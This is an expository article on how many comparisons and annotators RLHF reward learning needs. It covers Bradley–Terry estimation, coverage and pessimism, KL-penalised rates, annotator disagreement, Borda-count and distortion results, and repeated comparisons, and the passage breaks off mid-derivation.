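# Sample and labeler complexity of learning from the preferences of several annotators

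## Learning a reward from several people's comparisons

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learning method needs to reach a given accuracy. When the data are people's judgements, the number of people also matters, and labeler complexity is the number needed. A thousand judgements from one person support quite different conclusions about what people want than one judgement from each of a thousand people, even though the amount of data is the same.

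The main method for learning from such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model, a program that scores any response by how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of good answers and practice on tasks whose answers a program can check. Within that process, RLHF deals mostly with qualities that are hard to check or quantify, such as style.

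### From a comparison to a policy

To make a comparison, an annotator reads two responses, A and B, to a prompt x and picks one. That pick is the label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To get from picks to scores, one has to assume something about the form of the reward. Most of the theory uses a linear reward. A known function φ describes each response y to a prompt x by d numbers, its features, and a vector θ holds one weight for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum

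r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

The vector θ is the reward parameter, and it describes what the annotator values. A second assumption connects rewards to picks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose each response has two features, accuracy and brevity, scored from 0 to 1. Response A has the features (0.9, 0.2) and response B has (0.4, 0.7). An annotator with weights θ = (2, 1) assigns A a reward of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 and B a reward of 1.5. With this difference of 0.5, the annotator picks A with a probability of about 0.62. The probability would be 0.5 if the rewards were equal and about 0.95 if A's reward were 3 higher than B's.

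To fit the reward model, the developer uses the known labels and features to find the θ that makes those labels most probable. Because the formula contains only a difference of rewards, this reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, so if a feature has the same value in every response, its weight can't be determined from any number of labels.

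Some versions of the formula multiply the reward difference by an inverse temperature, β, which sets how strongly choices depend on rewards; at a high β, choices are nearly deterministic. β cannot be estimated separately from the size of the weights using labels alone. An annotator with β = 2 and weights (2, 1) has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 1 and weights (4, 2). Work that leaves β out, as most of the theory here does, therefore treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences.

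The last step is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt either a response or a probability for each possible response. The simplest method is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the fitted θ. In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving far from the model they started with, because a fitted reward has errors and optimisation tends to exploit them. Theorists often use pessimism instead, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward over all plausible reward parameters is highest. The success of this method depends on coverage, which is how well the compared examples span the feature directions that a policy uses.

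### Several annotators at once

So far there has been one θ. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each of k annotators a reward parameter of their own, θᵢ for annotator i. Each annotator labels n comparisons, which the developer fixes in advance, so that there are N = kn labels in all. A policy π gives annotator i an expected reward Jᵢ(π), and the average welfare of the policy is the mean of these over the annotators:

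W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + Jₖ(π)) / k.

A policy's suboptimality is how far its average welfare falls below that of the best available policy. If it is zero, no other available policy would serve the group better on average, though some members may still do badly.

Suppose a second annotator joins the first and cares mostly about brevity, with weights (0.5, 2). This annotator gets a reward of 0.85 from response A and 1.60 from response B. Averaged over the two people, A is worth 1.425 and B is worth 1.55, so the best policy gives B, and a policy that gives A has a suboptimality of 0.125. A vote would tie, but average welfare favors B because the second annotator's preference is stronger. The criterion therefore depends heavily on accepting the sizes of the weights as given.

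When rewards are linear, the average of the k rewards equals the reward under the average of the k parameter vectors, here (1.25, 1.5). A developer who knew this average vector could find the best policy without knowing anything else about the individuals, but learning it from labels is difficult.

### What the numbers stand for

Increasing any of k, n or d takes more resources. Increasing k, the number of annotators, means recruiting more people, and much of that work comes before they label anything. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put every annotator through a training phase and attention tests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on their personal history, participants first had to extract a profile from their own ChatGPT accounts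 and type in or dictate recent events.

The time each person spends grows with n, the number of comparisons they give. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large project to build reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators and reports that each labelled pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country, while the memory study paid $14 an hour.

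| Dataset | Annotators (k) | Average comparisons per annotator (n) | Total comparisons (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 1,473 | 169,352 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 | 27,172 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 | 233,319 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, after quality filtering | 87 | 9 | 821 |

The counts for the first three datasets come from Zhang and colleagues, and the averages are N divided by k. Anthropic's data and Community Alignment have total sizes of the same order of magnitude, but Anthropic's data comes from a small group of people who each labelled a great deal. PRISM, which was built to record how individuals differ, has many people and little data from each.

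The number of features, d, measures how rich the model is. The memory study used 12 in one of its experiments, including the number of headings, the relative length of the answer and whether it made unwarranted assumptions about the user. Features taken from inside a language model are far more numerous. Liu and colleagues list sizes from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. A short list of features may omit something people care about, but a longer one requires more comparisons, and the 18 from an average PRISM annotator cannot by themselves determine thousands of weights.

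### Why two annotators' labels differ

When two people label the same pair differently, the cause may be chance, real disagreement or deliberate misreporting. The labels look the same in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

The Bradley–Terry model already includes chance. Two annotators who both have the weights (2, 1) from the earlier example would pick the same response only 53% of the time, although they value the same things. Real people are also inconsistent. In the memory study, ten participants came back after three days and compared the same responses again without seeing their first answers. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two choices independent, someone who picks the response they like better 80% of the time would repeat their choices at that rate. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices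 they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, though ten people are a small sample.

Collecting more comparisons helps if errors are random, since they then tend to cancel, but not if they lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often do lean, though their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, not comparisons. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a greeting and a stock reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to see what preference would explain those scores. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict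 on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if even some of it is systematic bias, collecting more labels of the same sort will only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or down-weight answers with no preference behind them and redesign questions whose wording sways the answer.

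When annotators really disagree, their θᵢ differ. Such disagreement is common enough that a preference label typically has no "true label" to check it against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four responses apiece, some written to reflect opposing values. In every country, preferences varied widely between secular and traditional responses, and between responses that stressed self-expression and those that stressed security. Collecting more labels from the same annotators measures these differences more accurately but does not reduce them. The developer needs enough annotators to see the range of views, and a rule for combining them, such as average welfare.

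When each person labels a pair only once, it can be impossible to tell whether the labels vary because individuals choose partly at random or because people disagree. Suppose 60% of labels favour A. Everyone may lean slightly towards A, each choosing it 60% of the time, or six people in ten may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Both populations produce the same data. Distinguishing them requires asking the same person more than once or learning that person's tastes from other comparisons. Even repeated labels don't show whether people have different tastes or interpret the question differently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" may disagree even though each is perfectly consistent.

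Deliberate misreporting is different because the annotator knows what they prefer and labels otherwise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators become strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this by letting an annotator label as though they had some other reward parameter. In the running example, the first annotator could act as if accuracy had a weight of 4 instead of 2, and would then choose A about 82% of the time instead of 62%. No one could identify this as a lie from a handful of labels. With enough labels, though, the estimated mean would move from (1.25, 1.5) to (2.25, 1.5), and the policy would switch from B to A. The first annotator gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.75. More comparisons would not help, because they only make the estimate of the false parameter more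 precise. The developer has to defend against misreporting in how they combine reports, ideally with a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

A developer can do harm by mistaking one cause of disagreement for another. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority is sensible if they are careless, but it excludes a minority's views if they are sincere. Tired annotators and those without the relevant expertise also produce poor labels without bad intent. A rule against manipulation would not help in those cases, but rest, training or choosing different annotators would.

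### Whom the policy should serve

Average welfare, as defined above, is an average over the k annotators. Sometimes they are the people the system is meant to serve, as when a team trains an assistant for its own use, but more often they stand in for a much larger public. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their annotators represent the population they want to serve. Under that assumption, serving the annotators and serving the population are largely the same aim.

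The observed share of labels can differ from the population's preference for two reasons. The first is random sampling. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population's preference on a pair as the probability of choosing one side, averaged over everyone who might have been an annotator. If that average is 0.6 and 100 random people give one label each, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.05. Asking the same people repeatedly averages out their individual inconsistency, but not the error that comes from which 100 people were sampled. Only increasing the number of annotators, k, reduces that part of the error.

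The second is a pool that differs systematically from the public, which a larger k does not fix if recruitment stays the same. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models for detecting offensive language performed worse when trained on labels from unrepresentative annotators. Survey-style weights, which count under-represented groups more heavily, improved the models' calibration without any new labels. The weights can correct only for characteristics the developer has recorded, and they cannot supply the views of a group with no members in the pool.

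Whether disagreement counts as error depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so a departure from that judgement is a mistake. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. Under "evidence", annotators help to answer a question. If two people disagree about a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, at least one is wrong, but if the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of answers is what should be measured. Under "authority", a representative group has the right to decide, and a fair procedure should settle its disagreements. Average welfare suits annotators who speak for a community's preferences or decide on its behalf,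 and for them a dissenting label is an error only when it misstates what that annotator values.

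## Error with one annotator: features, comparisons and coverage

With a single annotator there is no disagreement to resolve, but the labels are still partly random. The developer uses n labels to estimate d weights and then chooses a policy based on them. The error in the weights is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The harm from the remaining error depends on which pairs the annotator compared.

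Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the version of this result that Kleine Buening and colleagues later applied to each annotator separately. The result assumes a linear reward, Bradley–Terry choices and independent labels. It also assumes that each feature vector has length at most L and that the parameter vector θ has length at most B. Finally, it assumes that the features are known and fixed, which is a simplification because developers often keep training the network that produces them.

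### Estimating the weights

For comparison j, let xⱼ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the logistic-regression fit described earlier, restricted to parameter vectors of length at most B. It minimises a loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the label) over the n comparisons.

The accuracy of θ̂ depends on the covariance matrix of the feature differences,

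Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n,

which describes how much the compared pairs differ in each direction. If no pair differs in brevity, the brevity entry is zero. The matrix also gives a convenient way to measure error. With Δ = θ̂ − θ, the quantity

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ)

is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs the annotator actually compared.

To bound this error, Zhu and colleagues look at the slope and the curvature of the loss. At the true θ the slope would be zero if labels came out exactly as often as the model predicts. Chance tilts it. Each label adds an independent error of limited size, and after rescaling by Σ each of the d directions contributes at most about 1/n to the squared slope, or d/n in total. The curvature determines how far such a tilt can move the minimum, and it is at least γΣ, where

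γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)).

Since θ̂ fits the labels at least as well as θ does, γ‖Δ‖² cannot exceed the size of the slope times ‖Δ‖. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖ gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ c √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here δ is the failure probability and c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The parameter vectors within this distance of θ̂ form a confidence set, an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions the annotator compared often and long in the others. If some direction has no comparisons, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which keeps the ellipsoid finite and slightly enlarges the bound.

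### What makes the error larger or smaller

The constant γ is the variance of a label when the two rewards differ by LB. At a difference of 1, the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time and γ is about 0.197. At a difference of 3, they pick it 95% of the time and γ is about 0.045. When the annotator nearly always picks the same response, the label shows which response is better but gives little information about how much better, and the estimate depends on both.

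The table starts from 12 features and a failure probability of 5%.

| Change | Effect on the error bound | Comparisons needed to keep the old bound |
|---|---|---|
| Features d rise from 12 to 24 | 1.34 times as large | 1.8 times as many |
| Comparisons n rise fourfold | half as large | – |
| LB rises from 1 to 3 | 4.4 times as large | 19 times as many |
| Failure probability δ falls from 5% to 1% | 1.05 times as large | 1.1 times as many |

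Doubling d doesn't quite double the number of comparisons needed, because the log(1/δ) term stays the same. Near-certainty takes few extra comparisons, because the number depends on δ only through log(1/δ).

LB matters far more, and the table may understate its effect on the bound. Zhu and colleagues state γ with LB, but their proof uses 2LB, because two feature vectors of length L can differ by as much as 2L. Using 2LB lowers γ from 0.105 to 0.0025 and multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1,800. These are worst-case figures because they assume that the rewards in every comparison differ by the largest amount possible, whereas most real pairs are closer.

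### From the weights to the policy

A developer cares about the weights only because they determine the policy. Let u be the average features of one policy minus those of another. The estimated difference in their rewards is off by Δ · u, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this error into two factors:

|Δ · u| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ × √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The first factor is the estimation error bounded earlier. The second is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the compared pairs differed less often in the direction u, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

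Suppose the annotator has the weights from the earlier example, 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and the policy must choose among three responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Brief | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Stock | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The annotator compares the accurate response with the stock one 99 times and the brief response with the stock one once. The accurate response differs from the stock one only in accuracy, and the brief response only in brevity, by 0.5 in each case. The diagonal entries of Σ are then 0.2475 for accuracy and 0.0025 for brevity. The coverage coefficient is √(0.25/0.2475), or about 1, for a move from the stock response to the accurate one, and √(0.25/0.0025), or 10, for a move to the brief one. The same bound on ‖Δ‖_Σ therefore allows about ten times as much error in the value of the brief response as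 in that of the accurate one.

If the accurate response wins 72 of its 99 comparisons, close to what the model predicts, the estimated accuracy weight is 1.96. The estimated brevity weight depends on a single label. The annotator picks the brief response with probability 0.62, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the brevity weight grows, so the estimate is finite only if the weight is capped. With a cap of 4 on each weight, the estimated advantage over the stock response is 0.98 for the accurate response and 2.00 for the brief one. A policy that acts on these estimates gives the brief response and loses 0.5.

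This happens in about 62% of possible datasets, so the average loss is about 0.31. The average loss would be the same even with 10,000 comparisons between the accurate and stock responses, if there were still only one comparison on brevity.

### Pessimism and its limits

Under pessimism, the developer judges each policy by its lowest reward over the confidence set. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so Zhu and colleagues measure rewards relative to a reference point and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In the example, this is the feature vector of the stock response, which appears in every comparison.

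With a confidence set of radius 0.5, the accuracy weight could be anywhere from about 0.96 to 2.97, and the brevity weight could take any value the cap allows. In the worst case, the accurate response scores 0.48 higher than the stock response, and the brief response scores 2 lower than the stock response. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the accurate response, which is the right choice.

The general argument is short. If the confidence set contains the true θ, the policy that pessimism picks is worth at least its own lowest value. That is at least the lowest value of the best policy, because pessimism picked the highest. And the lowest value of the best policy is below its true value by at most twice the radius times its coverage coefficient. The suboptimality is therefore at most

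2 × radius × coverage coefficient of the best policy.

Coverage of the other policies does not matter. A developer who acts on the plain estimate lacks this protection, because the policy that looks best may score highly because of an error in a poorly covered direction. Ruling this out requires good coverage of all policies, which also matters for limiting manipulation.

Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can do better than the plain estimate, using an example with four responses and three features. The annotator compares one pair n − 1 times and another pair once. With a probability of at least 0.26, the single label favours the worse response, and the plain estimate then leads to a response whose reward is at least 1 below the best. The average loss under the plain estimate stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, while the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations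 of the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the error ‖Δ‖_Σ fell as n grew, but the plain policy did not improve. The best response never appears in a comparison, yet it is well covered because it differs from a known response only in a feature that the annotator has compared many times.

Pessimism can miss the best response when the data hardly cover it. Suppose the labels came instead from the second annotator of the earlier example, who has weights of 0.5 and 2. The brief response is now the best, 1.0 better than the stock response, but it is the poorly covered one. The accurate response is better than the stock one by only 0.25, which is less than its margin of error. A pessimistic learner therefore keeps the stock response and loses 1.0. The bound allows for a loss this large because the coverage coefficient of the best policy is now 10.

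Better data would help both annotators. If the developer divided the 100 comparisons equally between the two pairs, both coefficients would be about 1.4. If the developer can choose comparisons during labelling, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference has the largest coverage coefficient.

### Why no method can do much better

No method can improve on maximum likelihood's √(d/n) rate in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that when d exceeds 6 and n is large enough, every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least order Λ√(d/n), where Λ is the largest value allowed for the coverage coefficient of the best policy.

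The construction divides the d features among d/3 prompts, so labels for one prompt give no information about another. Each prompt gets 3n/d comparisons, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of them test the response whose value is in doubt, which leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) useful labels per prompt. With that many labels, no method can reliably detect a reward gap much smaller than one over the square root of their number, which is of order Λ√(d/n). Any method will therefore sometimes choose wrongly on each prompt.

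This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on d, n and coverage. It does not show that the factor 1/γ is unavoidable, because the parameter vectors in the construction have length at most 1.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related lower bound, again in terms of coverage and dimension, for any method that learns only from comparisons collected in advance. It also cites an extreme case with two responses, where the starting model almost never produces the better one. A developer who samples from that model may never see the better response, and so may never get a label for it.

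### Dropping the cap on the weights

In the three-response example, the brevity weight of 4 came from the cap, not the data. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show when a developer can do without a cap. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, that labels are independent, and that the list of comparisons is fixed and sufficient to identify every weight. They also assume that the rewards within each compared pair differ by a bounded amount, but the developer need not build that bound into the estimate.

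Under these conditions, a finite and unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists with high probability once n exceeds a threshold of order

R³ μ d^1.5,

apart from logarithmic factors. R is the exponential of the largest reward difference among the compared pairs. Raising that difference from 1 to 3 multiplies R³ by about 400, so the threshold can be very demanding. The coherence level, μ, is the largest squared coverage coefficient of any compared pair, divided by d. It equals 1 when the comparisons cover all directions evenly. In the example with 99 comparisons of one pair and one of the other, it is 50, or n/2. Adding comparisons of the first pair raises the threshold as fast as it raises n, so the developer gets no closer to a reliable estimate.

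Beyond a somewhat higher threshold, which grows between d^1.5 and d² depending on the design, Li and Xu obtain a sharper error bound. The squared length of Δ is at most of order

tr(I⁻¹) log d / n,

where I is the Fisher information, a version of Σ that weights each comparison by the variance of its label. The trace, tr, adds up the uncertainty in each direction. Earlier bounds for capped estimates, including that of Zhu and colleagues, in effect multiply the uncertainty of the worst direction by d. Suppose there are 12 features, eleven with an uncertainty of 4 and one, hardly compared, with 400. The trace is 444, while 12 times the worst value is 4,800. One neglected feature still makes the estimate poor, but it does not make the other eleven look equally bad.

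Large reward differences also matter less under the new bound. If every compared pair differed in reward by 3 instead of 1, the Fisher information would fall by a factor of about 4.4, and the developer would need about 4.4 times as many comparisons for the same error bound, rather than 19 times as many. This holds only above the thresholds, which rise steeply with R. Li and Xu also show that no estimator can improve on their rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on R. Their results concern the weights, so a policy chosen from those weights still depends on coverage.

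### Faster rates with a penalty

Exact pessimism is hard to carry out when the reward model is a neural network, because the developer would have to search a complicated confidence set. Developers instead rely on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reference policy. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy then maximises

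expected reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where a larger η means a weaker penalty.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the plain estimate can be enough under this objective. The best penalised policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(η) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so a lucky label can no longer make the policy switch entirely to one response.

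The penalty also makes the error shrink faster as comparisons are added. Near the peak of a smooth curve, a small step sideways lowers the height by an amount proportional to the square of the step. Similarly, the loss in the penalised objective is at most η times the average squared error in the estimated rewards. That squared error is of order 1/n, so the loss is too, whereas the loss in the unpenalised reward is of order 1/√n. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many comparisons with the penalty and a hundred times as many without it.

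For Bradley–Terry labels collected in advance, Wu and colleagues prove that a loss of at most ε requires no more than about

6η exp(2η + 1) × C × log(M/δ) / ε

comparisons. M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must be finite and include the true one. For linear rewards, a fine grid of parameter vectors can stand in for the full set, and log M then grows roughly in proportion to d. C is a stricter kind of coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses and how often the data contain it. If the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, C is close to 1. If the reference policy can produce a response that the data lack, C is infinite. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, where the best response never appears in the data.

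The factor 6η exp(2η + 1) is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the exponential term as a limitation and leave open whether it is necessary. Their experiments used η = 1, with six possible responses and new labels arriving during training. The plain estimate had only a slightly higher cumulative loss than methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses.

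The faster rate also applies to a different target, the penalised optimum, which is not the policy with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives the best response 10% of the time, the standard guarantee is that the penalised optimum falls short of the highest reward by at most log(10)/η, or about 2.3/η. Reducing this bound to 0.1 requires η to be about 23, and exp(2η + 1) then exceeds 10²⁰. The result therefore gives no useful guarantee to a developer who wants the highest reward rather than a modest improvement on the starting model.

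Pessimism still helps with the penalty in place. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods reach the same 1/n rate with only polynomial dependence on η, and need data that cover only the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports upper and lower bounds for this setting that both grow in proportion to η. Without pessimism, covering only the best policy may not be enough. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with a single decision in which the plain estimate fails despite the penalty. The learner in that example observes rewards directly, so the example does not show whether the same failure occurs with comparisons.

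## How many comparisons each annotator must give

If annotators disagree and each compares a pair of responses only once, even an unlimited number of annotators may not be enough to determine which response has the higher average utility, although labels from a single annotator do become more informative as they accumulate. Utility here means reward, and it ranges from 0 to 1 unless an example uses another scale.

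### An example in which the better response loses

Suppose β = 10 and a developer wants to know which of two responses, A and B, is better on average. Of the annotators, 70% prefer B by 0.2 and 30% prefer A by 0.8. The average advantage of A is

0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator in the majority picks A with a probability of 0.119, the logistic function of −2. An annotator in the minority almost always picks A. Overall, A wins

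0.7 × 0.119 + 0.3 × 0.9997 = 0.383

of the comparisons, so it loses the vote despite being better on average. Asking more people only makes the wrong answer more certain. With 25 annotators, A still has about a 12% chance of getting most of the labels, but with 1,000 it has practically none.

This happens because the logistic function is nonlinear, so averaging the annotators' choice probabilities is not the same as applying the function to their average preference. If everyone preferred A by the average amount, 0.10, A would win 73% of comparisons. But the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the minority's preference, though four times as strong as the majority's, moves the choice probability only 1.3 times as far from one half. Once a choice is nearly certain, a stronger preference barely changes the labels.

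A better estimator would not help. In a second population, everyone prefers B by 0.048. A again wins 38.3% of comparisons, so single labels from the two populations have the same distribution, even though A is better on average in the first and B in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous labels under any continuous model of choice, not only Bradley–Terry.

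A second answer from each annotator would distinguish the two populations, because 31% of annotators in the divided one would pick A both times, compared with 15% in the uniform one.

### Why a pooled reward model ranks by Borda count

A pooled reward model gives each response one reward and fits those rewards to everyone's labels. Slightly raising a response's reward changes the log-likelihood in proportion to its actual wins minus the wins the model predicts. At the maximum this difference is zero, so the fitted model predicts as many wins for each response as the data contain. If all responses are compared with the same mix of opponents, the ones that win more often get higher rewards.

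The share of comparisons a response wins against a random opponent is its normalised Borda count, named after a voting rule. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on labels without a separate reward model. Adapting a result of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO also favours responses in order of Borda count when data are plentiful. The proof assumes that each response can have its own reward. Fitting a linear reward with few features matches only the total of each feature among the winners, so the reward need not follow the Borda order.

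Borda count can favour a response that nobody feels strongly about. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, with β = 1, three equally common groups judge long, medium and short summaries. The first group gives them rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second gives 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either of the others, so Borda count ranks them first.

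The Borda ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In another example, two groups are equally common. One gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. The Borda ranking puts the second response first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but puts the first response first when the third makes up 4%. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 136 of them.

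### How much welfare single comparisons can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They let the number of annotators go to infinity, so the losses do not come from small samples. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

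(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information about which response is best. With β = 10, suppose 9.1% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 90.9% give that response 0 and each of the others 0.02. Every pair then splits 50–50, even though the first response has an average utility of 0.091, five times the 0.018 of any other. If there are many responses, a guess from these labels will almost always miss it.

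The factor of 5 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. At β = 10, a slight preference shifts the choice probability by 2.5 per unit of utility, but the strongest possible preference shifts it by only 0.5 per unit. Comparisons can therefore overweight slight preferences by up to a factor of 5.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. The policy with the highest average utility cannot beat it either, and since comparisons misstate relative strengths by at most the factor above, that policy's average utility can be higher by at most the same factor. Standard RLHF, which follows the Borda count, does worse. These are the values that the formulas of Gölz and colleagues give when the policy may move freely away from the starting model:

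| β | Nash learning, and the lower bound for any method | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as a plausible value. At that value, an annotator picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two.

If the policy must stay close to a reference policy, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons set responses a and b against a much more popular response c, which the reference policy almost never gives. Most people slightly prefer a to b, but both lose to c so heavily that this preference hardly shows in the comparisons. A tiny minority who love b can then give it a higher reward than a. Because the policy cannot move far towards c, RLHF makes it favour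 b over a. If the developer does not draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

With two or more comparisons per person, the lower bound no longer applies to every method, because a method can use the patterns within each person's answers. It still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses head-to-head against every other) no more than an equal share of the probability. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods, so more comparisons per person do not improve their worst case. In the 70/30 example, A is a Condorcet loser but has the highest average utility. A method that maximises average utility must therefore sometimes choose a response that most people reject, which some would see as a fault in that goal.

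### Asking the same question again

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times, m, one annotator must compare the same pair. They rank language models, and each sample is a person with a task, but the argument also applies to ranking responses. They assume that β is known and that an annotator's repeated answers are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model. The gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options in the ranking.

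The obvious method is to estimate each annotator's utility difference by maximum likelihood, restricted to the range from −1 to 1, and then average the estimates. With m = 1, every estimate is either 1 or −1, so averaging them is just a vote. With larger m, the restriction introduces a bias. If the true difference is 1, extra losses by chance lower the estimate, but extra wins cannot raise it above 1, so the estimate is too low on average, by an amount of order 1/√m. For a true difference of −1/2, which is well inside the range, the bias is only of order 1/m.

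These errors do not cancel. In Aiyer and Shao's counterexample, slightly more than a third of people have a difference of 1 and the rest have −1/2. The true average is just above zero, but the average estimate is below zero however many people take part. The naive method therefore needs at least order 1/gap² repetitions, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many.

### The harmonic-number estimator

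The bias can be made much smaller with a different formula. Let p be the probability that an annotator picks A. The utility difference is the log-odds divided by β, and the standard series for the logarithm gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pʲ − (1 − p)ʲ) / j, summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

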